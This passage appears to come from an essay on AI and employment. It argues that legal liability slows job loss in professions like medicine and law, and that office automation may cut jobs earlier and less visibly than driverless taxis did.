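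Liability and permission should also delay job loss in any profession where the law requires a qualified person to answer for the result. This applies to doctors, auditors and lawyers who appear in court, but to very few programmers and few people in marketing or customer support. For two occupations that AI can do equally well, the delay could therefore be almost nothing in one and decades in the other.

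Office automation also faces a delay that driverless taxis mostly avoided, because a firm usually has to reorganise its work before AI saves it much money. A passenger can take a driverless car without changing her routine, since the car does exactly what the driver did. In this respect, the history of driverless cars probably makes office automation look easier than it will be.

A robotaxi is of little use until it can do the whole trip, and then each one does a driver's whole job. Office AI becomes useful when it can do a tenth of someone's work, and the person keeps the other nine tenths, often with more of it to do. An employer who needs fewer people can then wait for some to leave, or hire fewer graduates. Job loss in offices may therefore begin at an earlier stage of the technology than it did in taxis, and be much harder to see.
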